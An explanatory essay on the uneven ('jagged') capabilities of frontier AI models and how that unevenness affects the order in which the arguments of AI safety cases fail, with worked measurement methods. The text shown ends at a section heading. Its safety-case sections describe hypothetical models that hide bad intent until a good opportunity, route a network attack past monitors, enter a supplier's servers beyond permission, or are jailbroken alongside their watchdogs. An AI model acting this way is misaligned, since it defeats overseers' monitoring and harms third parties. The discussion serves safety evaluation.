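# Uneven AI Capabilities and the Timing of Safety-Case Failure

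## What jaggedness means and what a safety case claims

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, match human experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers use the term jaggedness for this pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which differs markedly from that of humans. Jaggedness matters for safety because developers and regulators must judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and much of their evidence concerns what the model can and cannot do. If its abilities improve at different speeds, one argument for its safety may fail while another still holds.

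A vision test from July 2026 is a clear example of jaggedness. *An Exam for Active Observers* introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly to scan all of it for scattered evidence, follow a connected line without losing the place, or compare small details in regions far apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which topped most leaderboards for reasoning and programming, solved 3.5% of the items. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. Three people are a small sample, but the gap of about 85 points is too large for the exact human average to matter much.

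Newer models show a similar contrast. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra could analyse scientific data, build a website and help install and test software, and that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that none of the eight models it compared, including Astra, scored above 28% on counting.

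People are uneven too, and whole populations find some tasks harder than others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the typical human pattern as its reference. It counts a model as smooth if the model is strong where people are strong and weak where people are weak, whatever its overall level. It also proposes a jaggedness index, which measures the unevenness as a single number. Jaggedness in this sense is a mismatch with human expectations. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can surely count the objects in a photograph, but an observer who assumes the same of a model can be wrong.

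### Where the idea came from

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with seemingly basic ones. According to Morris and colleagues, he found that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and the ActiveVision results fit it well. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a weakness that doesn't fit. It handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which computers normally do well. Weak spots can therefore change with the technology, so a list of them from one generation of systems is a poor guide to the next.

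The word "jagged" entered the discussion with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consulting workforce below management. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course on prompting.

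About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market, in 18 steps that ran from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated their answers 32% higher on average. (That is the figure in the later journal version; One Useful Thing, the newsletter of the co-author Ethan Mollick, had earlier given 40%.)

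The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The researchers designed this task so that the spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes overturned the conclusion it suggested. GPT-4 got the answer wrong when given all the material. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. The share fell to 70.6% among those who used GPT-4, and to 60% among those who had also taken the prompting course. Still, the write-ups from consultants who used GPT-4 scored higher for coherence than those from consultants who worked alone.

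These results concern GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and they measure people working with the model, not the model by itself. The researchers also picked the brand task because GPT-4 failed it, so the experiment does not show how often a working consultant would run into such a task. Two findings remain relevant. Tasks that seemed similarly difficult fell on different sides of the boundary of what GPT-4 could do, and skilled professionals working in their own field did not see where that boundary was.

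The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a year later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a post of 25 July 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Karpathy was struck that models able to solve complex mathematics problems gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the consultant study, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. In a later example, from an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, a software engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk.

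The same feature reports that Karpathy contrasted models with people. He wrote that a person's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. In a model, these abilities need not be linked in this way. If they were, a regulator could learn most of what there is to know about the model from one overall score.

Mollick now argues, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), that the jaggedness of Anthropic's newest model lies in taste and judgment and no longer in simple errors. When asked for original research, the model chose a good question and a clever design, but it produced 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. These are one experienced user's impressions of work in text and code, so they do not conflict with the low scores on visual tests, which measure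 a different ability in other models. They do suggest that looking for silly mistakes is becoming a worse way to find a model's weaknesses.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from safety engineering, and six industries in the United Kingdom use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how an AI developer could write one. The developer first describes the system and the setting in which it will run, then names specific unacceptable outcomes and argues that each is improbable enough over a fixed period. The threshold might be a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. An evaluator, such as a regulator, judges the argument, monitors the system after release, and withdraws approval if new evidence undermines the argument. A safety case therefore holds for one setting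 and one period, and it can lapse when the model, its tools or its users change.

Safety engineers have objected to how the AI field has adopted safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises frontier developers' understanding of what safety cases are for, and draws on established methods of hazard and risk assessment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that analysts ordinarily list the hazards first and often build a separate argument for each. Jaggedness is another reason to work this way, because a model may be very poor at one kind of harm and expert at another, in which case the unqualified claim that it "is not dangerous" has no definite meaning.

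### Three reasons why an attack would not happen

Suppose a user asks a model for help breaking into a company's computer network to steal its records. The model's developer could give an evaluator three different reasons to expect no harm.

An **inability argument** claims that a model could not cause a given harm even if it or its user tried. The developer assumes that every restriction is gone, as if anyone could download the model and alter it. A red team (people paid to think like attackers) lists the ways the model could help with a break-in and devises proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that stand in for the real ones. If the model fails these even after extra training on worked examples, the developer concludes that it would also fail at a real break-in.

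One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or lacked the right software around the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin, the distance between the model's present ability and the level at which the safety argument stops holding.

A developer who makes a safeguard argument concedes that the model can help with an attack but claims that measures around it would prevent the harm. A filter might block the request, a second model might watch the output for attack code, and staff might close the user's account. The developer must also prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filter. The red team now looks for ways around these measures, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with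 requests it would normally refuse.

The **propensity argument** is that a model able to cause the harm would not try to. It matters most when nobody has asked for anything criminal. Suppose a user owns a network and wants its defences tested. A capable model might complete the test as instructed, or it might break into a supplier's servers because that route looked quicker. The developer supports the argument with evidence that the model has acted as intended across many varied situations, and with reason to expect that it will continue to do so after release.

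This division derives from Clymer and colleagues, who explain their four categories by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be a person who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference), just as a credible AI adviser may judge that another system is safe. Deference has no counterpart among the three arguments above. It delegates the assessment, and the adviser would still need some reason for its verdict. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also uses three levels, which it names inability, control and alignment.

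Two smaller differences affect what counts as evidence. Clymer and colleagues put resistance to jailbreaks under trustworthiness, because it is a trait of the model's behaviour. In the network example it belongs with the safeguards, since a refusal that withstands jailbreak attempts serves the same purpose as a filter. They also list unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, as a control measure. But if the removal works, the model has lost the ability, and the developer is again arguing from inability.

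### One ability or several

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on their four categories of argument in sequence, mostly inability at first, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference. Their diagram of this succession has a single axis, the power of the AI system. It is convenient for planners because in it, each argument weakens as power grows and the next is ready to replace it.

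This picture assumes that the arguments fail one at a time, but there is reason to doubt that they will, because all three depend on limits to what the model can do. Inability arguments do so most plainly. A safeguard argument also includes an inability claim, that neither the user nor the model can get round the measures. A propensity argument depends on ability less obviously. Its evidence is observed good behaviour, and Clymer and colleagues worry about a system that behaves well only until it has a promising opportunity to do otherwise. Waiting for the right moment takes skill. A model that is good at long-range planning might therefore carry a network attack through to the end, route it past the monitor, and give testers no sign beforehand that it would try.

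Planning would then be a common cause, meaning one change that weakens several supposedly separate arguments at once. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with an independent brake on each wheel, which survives a snapped cable provided that the brakes do not all fail together. In their AI example, several watchdog models check a working model, and a single jailbreak might both corrupt the working model and disable the watchdogs. The same concern applies to the arguments in a safety case, because a developer who presents three of them invites the evaluator to rely on the other two if one fails.

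Jaggedness makes a different outcome possible. Morris and colleagues imagine a model with high skill in cyberattacks and low resistance to jailbreaks. The inability and safeguard arguments would both be weak for that model, but we could infer nothing about its propensity. They also suggest that a very jagged system may be unable to carry out a plan that spans several fields unless a person fills the gaps in its abilities. Such a model might be dangerous when used by a skilled criminal but unable to run an attack alone. The warning sign would be a general rise in its weaker abilities, since complex attacks rarely depend on one narrow skill. Morris and colleagues offer all this as conjecture and call for empirical work.

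The arguments need not fail in the textbook order. A model might start trying to enter networks it has no permission to access before it is skilled enough to succeed. The propensity argument would then fail first, but this would matter little while the inability argument still held. It would matter later, once the model became skilled enough to succeed and the developer had one fewer argument to fall back on.

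Whether the three arguments depend on one ability or several is an empirical question. If they depend on one, its growth is a common cause of failure, and the second and third arguments add much less protection than they appear to. If they depend on several, the arguments may fail at different times, in an order that no single score predicts.

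## How unevenness is measured

To check whether a model's abilities rise together or separately, an evaluator first needs the model's capability profile. This is its measured performance on each of a set of tasks or abilities, without averaging. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to build such a profile and reduce it to a jaggedness index. They left estimates for particular models to later research, so their one worked example only illustrates the arithmetic.

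### From test scores to an index

An evaluator first chooses what to measure. One option is a cognitive framework, which divides ability into the areas psychologists use, such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. It needs only ten to twenty categories, so a developer can show the whole profile on one page. But a model's scores on tests of these areas may not predict what it can do in practice, and the tests may miss skills that people don't have.

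A framework of practical skills, such as coding, writing and mathematics, is easier for buyers and regulators to interpret, and many existing benchmarks fit it. But lists of skills can be long. An American occupational database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. An evaluator who picks a shorter list may have no principled reason for the selection. Morris and colleagues also consider measuring deployed impacts, meaning the tasks people actually use AI for. This would suit policymakers who worry about jobs, but the data arrive late and the economic value of a task changes over time. For a safety case about breaking into computer networks, practical skills seem the best fit, because the hazard consists of skills such as finding flaws in software.

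The evaluator also needs a group of people to compare the model with. Data on ordinary adults are easier to find than data on experts, but Morris and colleagues think experts may be the more useful comparison for skills that matter to safety or the economy. For cybersecurity, for example, the comparison would be with expert programmers.

Different tests have different units, so the next step converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around that average.) The evaluator then clips extreme values at a limit:

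$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average human score, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the human scores, $C$ is the limit (for example, 3), and $z'_i$ is the clipped z-score. Without a limit, one task on which the model far outscored every human could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do could give an infinite value.

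The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

$N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar{z}'$ is the mean of the clipped z-scores. $J$ ranges from 0 to $C$, where 0 means the model is equally far above (or below) the human average on every task.

The worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, on which the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME and 41% on ARC:

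$$\frac{13.20-6.24}{3.5}=1.99 \qquad\qquad \frac{41-64.2}{22.8}=-1.02$$

If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model was in about the top 3% of experts at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. The mean of its two z-scores is 0.49 and each lies 1.50 away from it, so $J$ is 1.50. (With only two tasks, $J$ is always half the gap between them.)

| Model | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | Mean z-score | J |
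|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tests but much more on the puzzles, so its index is 0.60 lower. This comparison of two tasks illustrates the method but does not establish a trend. Morris and colleagues call it a simplified scenario and do not specifically endorse these benchmarks.

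Even a well-founded $J$ would leave out information that a safety case needs. If Model A has a z-score of +2 for persuasion and −1 for cyberattacks, and Model B has −1 for persuasion and +2 for cyberattacks, both have a $J$ of 1.5, but a regulator worried about network break-ins would treat them very differently. The index also doesn't measure the overall level of ability. If a new model were one standard deviation better than its predecessor at everything, $J$ would stay the same as long as no score hit the limit. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in $J$ may be an early warning for safety, but a small change is no reassurance, because a common cause could raise all the abilities behind a safety case together without changing $J$.

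### How the choices change the answer

The index depends on which tasks are included. Gemini 2.5 Pro's $J$ falls from 1.50 to 1.23 if we add a task on which its z-score is 0.49, the mean of its other two. If the added task has a z-score of −3 instead, $J$ rises to 2.05. If we add nine more mathematics tests to the original two tasks, each with a z-score of +1.99, $J$ falls below 0.9, although the model is still just as bad at the puzzles.

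Existing tests cover some abilities much better than others. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point to useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but see large gaps for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). An index computed from existing tests would therefore give the well-covered abilities more weight. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, fixes ten faculties in advance and gives a system one score for each.

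The baseline matters just as much. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME comparison group as experts but do not describe the ARC group that way. Suppose the AIME group were instead ordinary adults who averaged 1 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both figures are invented). Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics z-score would then be about 8, which clips to 3. $J$ would rise from 1.50 to 2.01, or to about 4.6 without clipping, even though the model's answers had not changed.

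A test's maximum score also limits the z-score a model can reach. With the published baselines, a perfect AIME score gives a z-score of 2.50 and a perfect ARC score gives 1.57. Both are below 3, so clipping did not affect the worked example. But a model that answered everything correctly on both tests would still have a $J$ of 0.47, only because people's scores are distributed differently on the two.

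Clipping can understate unevenness once models are far above the human range. Suppose an older model has z-scores of +2.5 and 0, and a newer one has +6 and +1. Without clipping, $J$ doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. With a limit of 3, the newer model's +6 becomes +3 and its $J$ falls to 1.0, so it looks smoother than the older model.

Clipping can also hide changes at the bottom of the scale. On ActiveVision, the test of repeated looking, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of items against a human average of 96.1%. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 5 points (again an invented figure), its z-score would be about −17, which clips to −3. A successor that solved 70% would have a z-score of about −5, which also clips to −3. $J$ would not change, even though a safety case that relied on the weakness would have lost most of its margin.

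Morris and colleagues admit that any limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). They also mention the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. Using it would make the index more stable, but for safety, a single extreme peak may be the most important part of the profile. Evaluators who publish $J$ should therefore probably publish the unclipped z-scores too.

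Burnell and colleagues use percentiles instead. For each faculty, they would report the share of people whom the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Percentiles are easy to understand and do not assume a normal distribution. They still have a ceiling, since a system slightly better than everyone in the sample and one vastly better would both score 100%.

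### Rating what each question demands

A z-score shows that a model did badly at a task, but not why. Suppose two models fail the same test of breaking into a network, one because it lacks knowledge of the software and the other because it loses track of a long sequence of steps. An attacker could give the first model a manual, so its failure is much weaker evidence for an inability argument than the second model's.

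Tests made for people are of limited help in measuring unevenness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that these tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is a human adult, and that they rarely specify which abilities an item requires or how much of each.

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), a method Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, rates how much each test question demands on 18 dimensions, including reasoning, attention, metacognition and knowledge of different sciences. Each dimension has a rubric, which experts helped to write, for assigning these levels. A question might demand a great deal of scientific knowledge and hardly any attention, for example. The researchers then work out how often a model succeeds at each level of each demand. The resulting 18 curves show roughly where the model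 begins to fail.

An evaluator can use these curves to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. The ADeLe Team reports the accuracy of such predictions for 15 models as an AUROC, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would give 0.5. The values ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 for new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.732 to 0.851 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. The predictions are useful but far from certain, and a safety case about a rare catastrophe would need more evidence than a method's ability to rank successes above failures.

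The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those the questions tested. The overlap was at most 40% of all the abilities on either list, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. If this is right, a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures, and a capability profile built from such labels could put the peaks in the wrong places.

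Like $J$, ADeLe depends on a prior choice of what to measure, in this case 18 dimensions. The ADeLe Team replies that this choice matters less than whether the resulting profile predicts performance. The published results, first released in March 2025, cover models including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 but none of the much stronger systems released since. The first version was for language models and left images to later extensions, so it would not have caught the failures on ActiveVision.

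### Unevenness between similar tasks

Any score for a whole test also hides the unevenness within it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a common experience in which a model answers one prompt correctly and then confidently gives a wrong answer to one that looks similar. Two models that each solved 41% of the ARC puzzles would have the same z-score, even if one reliably solved the simpler puzzles and the other's successes followed no discernible pattern.

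*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured this "local jaggedness" in card games. The researchers' program generates new two-player betting games, so models are unlikely to have seen the rules in training. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, nine models played almost 37,000 matches across 50 games. The researchers described each game by six properties, such as how many situations can arise, how strongly early decisions affect later payoffs, and how much a small mistake hurts a player's results. Games with similar values on all six count as neighbours.

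They then estimated each model's overall strength, $\alpha_m$, as its average winning margin in chips per game, adjusted for the opponents it faced. They made the same estimate for each game $g$ separately, $\alpha_{m,g}$, and calculated how far the model departed from its usual strength:

$$d_{m,g}=\frac{\alpha_{m,g}-\alpha_m}{\sigma_g}$$

The divisor $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of all winning margins in that game, which stops games with high stakes from dominating. For each game, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of $d$ across the game and its three nearest neighbours. Local jaggedness, $J_m$, is the average of these 50 standard deviations. A neighbourhood contributes zero if the model's departures are 0.2 in all four games, but 0.2 if they are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2.

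| Model | Strength (chips per game) | Local jaggedness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.85 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.83 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.64 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.37 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.25 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.05 | 0.037 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.35 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.37 | 0.152 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally strong, but GPT-5.4's advantage varied more between similar games. Llama 3.3 was the most uneven, partly because it lost by large margins in most games. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.138 to 0.165, was entirely above every other model's. The intervals for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 overlapped, so their order is uncertain.

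Two things can inflate these values. If a model gets steadily better as games become more complex, its performance will differ somewhat between neighbouring games, even if it is quite predictable. Noise also adds to the spread, because each estimate for a single game comes from a limited number of matches. In a later version of the study, with twelve models and a new set of five properties, noise accounted for roughly half of the raw variation in how models' relative strengths changed from game to game. Noise can also inflate Morris and colleagues' index. A model with truly equal abilities on two tasks would get a $J$ of 0.3 if measurement error moved one z-score up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.3.

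The later version also includes GPT-6 Astra, which was the strongest model on the hardest third of the games (+1.29 chips per game) but only average on the easiest third (−0.03). These figures are less certain than those for the older models because GPT-6 Astra faced at most three opponents in any one game.

$J_m$ compares models with one another and $J$ compares them with people, so their values are not interchangeable. A mediocre model can also be locally smooth, as DeepSeek V3.1 was. Local jaggedness still matters for inability arguments, in which developers test a model on proxy tasks and infer that it would fail at the real one. That inference is weaker when the model's performance varies more between similar tasks. Shadarevian and colleagues studied betting games, and it is not yet known whether proxies for cyberattacks or weapons work show the same pattern.

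### Measuring a model or a system

A model can have quite different profiles with and without tools. GPT-3 was unreliable at arithmetic, but a calculator would have removed most of that weakness and lowered its $J$ without changing the model. Morris and colleagues' method compares a bare model with unaided people, and they call this comparison a simplification. They suggest also measuring the whole system, including its tools and interface.

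Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend testing the whole system by default, because developers often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone also provides little information about a product that people use with search, code execution or other models attached. But when the whole system is tested, the score depends partly on the harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. They compare treating a gain from tools as a gain in the model's ability to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. They want human participants to have the same instructions and access to tools as the system, which keeps the comparison fair but makes it harder to isolate any one faculty.

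*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes a check on how much of a profile depends on such support. The evaluator records a system's scores in ten areas, repeats the tests after removing tools or adding delays, and calculates the correlation between the two profiles. A high correlation means the system is still strong in the same areas. The method also compares the average scores, because the correlation can stay high even if the system has become less capable overall. The correlation can also stay high when the system becomes less jagged. If every area's score moved halfway towards the average, the correlation would be perfect, but the spread would halve.

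Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks record from the jaggedness that users perceive, which also depends on how well users write prompts and which tasks they bring. An inability argument must cover the strongest system that a determined attacker could assemble. A developer who tests only the bare model, or watches only what typical customers achieve, will overestimate the safety margin wherever a cheap tool can make up for what the model lacks.

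## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or several

A capability profile lists a model's abilities separately, but those abilities may be correlated across models. If models that are good at coding are usually also good at chemistry and planning, an evaluator could infer much of a model's profile from a few tests. There is strong evidence for this pattern, but its cause is much less certain, and individual models can still be very uneven.

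### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly benchmarks rank models using the rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to the notes on method), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so subject matter makes little difference to how similarly two benchmarks rank models.

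Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They examined 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found that the scores were positively correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gives the average correlation in that study as 0.73, and found an average of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks in July 2026.

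These correlations do not necessarily contradict Karpathy's remark that abilities go together in people but need not do so in models. Epoch AI's data covers very different models. The results for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The correlations also compare models with one another, whereas jaggedness is a comparison between a model and people.

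### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests (all the scores are invented):

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 4% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 16% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 16% |

Principal component analysis finds one number per model that preserves as much of this table as possible. The analyst first rescales each column so that the four models have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise mathematics would count for more than clock reading just because its scores are more spread out. The analyst then multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results for each model, choosing the weights that make the models' totals differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must sum to 1, or the totals could grow without limit.)

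Here the best weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the other tests. Models A to D get totals of −2.19, −0.73, 0.73 and 2.19, which have a variance of 2.67. Each of the three rescaled columns has a variance of 1, so the table's total variance is 3, and this first component captures 89% of it. All three weights are positive, so the component works like an overall score.

The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0 for mathematics, 0.71 for coding and −0.71 for clock reading. Models A and D score above zero on it because, compared with the other models, they are better at coding than at clock reading. It captures the other 11% of the variance.

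Factor analysis starts from a different assumption. It treats part of each score as the result of abilities that several tests share, and the rest as specific to one test, including luck and the quirks of the test's format. With one shared factor, the equation is

$$z_{ij}=\lambda_j f_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, $f_i$ is the model's level on the shared factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that test. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. Each additional factor adds another term like the first.

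A component's share is a percentage of the total variance, including noise, while researchers often report a factor's share as a percentage of the common variance, which is the variance the tests share. In both methods, the general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores between models.

### Why a strong general factor allows extreme jaggedness

Model D solves 90% of the coding problems but reads only 16% of the clocks. Most adults can read a clock, so model D is extremely jagged, yet one component captures 89% of the variation between the four models. This is possible because the rescaling subtracts the models' average score on each benchmark, which leaves only the differences between them. All four models read clocks very poorly, and the subtraction removes that shared weakness.

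The same thing happens with scores that compare models with people. Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 2 below it in clock reading, and its successor is 4 above and 1 below. Both scores rise together, so they would add to the evidence for a general factor. But the gap between them is still 5 standard deviations, and the jaggedness index, without clipping, is still 2.5.

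Even a theory with only one ability allows very different scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a theory to compare models that had taken different tests, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65. With $\alpha_b = 1$, the formula predicts that GPT-5 will score 93% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 21% on one of difficulty 4.

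A single underlying ability would make the order in which safety arguments fail easier to predict, but it would not make them fail at the same time. Suppose an inability argument stops holding at a capability of 3.0 and a safeguard argument at 4.1 (both figures are invented). Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the two arguments would fail two years apart, even though growth in the same ability would cause both failures.

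### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. They do not believe that one number really describes a model, and some of the formula's errors formed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

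Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of much the same data. The first component captured about half the variance. All the main benchmarks had positive weights on it, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tests in which a model works through a long task on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). They were negative for video questions (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".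 The errors in Ho and colleagues' predictions fit this description, but they come from nearly the same scores, so they do not independently confirm it.

Missing results are a weakness of this analysis. Ho and colleagues had fewer than a fifth of the 6,802 possible results for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps in its own table with weighted averages from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar results on the tests they share would also score similarly on the others, an assumption that may exaggerate the first component.

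The first component's share also depends on which benchmarks are included. In a table with 39 rescaled columns, each contributes only 2.6% of the total variance, so a test of an unusual ability could be completely independent of the rest and hardly reduce that share. Zhu's 12 benchmarks include no image test, because too few models had results on the only candidate. The first component there captured 79.4% of the variance, far more than in Epoch AI's table, and the absence of vision tests may be part of the reason. A high average over mostly academic and coding tests does not show whether a particular dangerous ability follows the general factor, which is what matters for safety.

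### Models that differ mainly in age or size

Scores can correlate strongly even if the abilities behind them are unrelated. Suppose developers release four models in 2024, with scores for coding and vision of (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Within this group, a model's coding score doesn't help predict its vision score, and the correlation is 0. By 2026 developers have worked on both abilities, and four new models score 6 points higher on each: (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7) and (9, 9). The correlation within the new group is also 0, but across all eight models it is 0.9.

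Zhu tried to measure how much of the general factor comes from this effect. The data came from a leaderboard where one company, Artificial Analysis, tests all the models in the same way. It listed 548 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting), and 421 had enough scores to meet a rule Zhu had set in advance. The main findings come from the 96 configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks.

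In Zhu's three-factor analysis of benchmark scores, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in the models' levels on this factor. Zhu then subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's release date and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to +32.7 points. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and fell by 24.1 points. Release date probably explains part of the general factor, but a large part seems to remain among models of the same age.

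Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score predicted by each model's size.

Kearns's results support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and size explained only 47% of the variation in his largest factor. In an ordinary analysis, this factor had 72% of the common variance. His main evidence is that two factors, with 41% and 36%, replaced it once he included size and stretched the scale of the scores near the top and bottom. But stretching the scale without including size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%),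 so the change of scale seems to account for the split. On Zhu's data, a similar change of scale had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

### Why studies count one, three or eight factors

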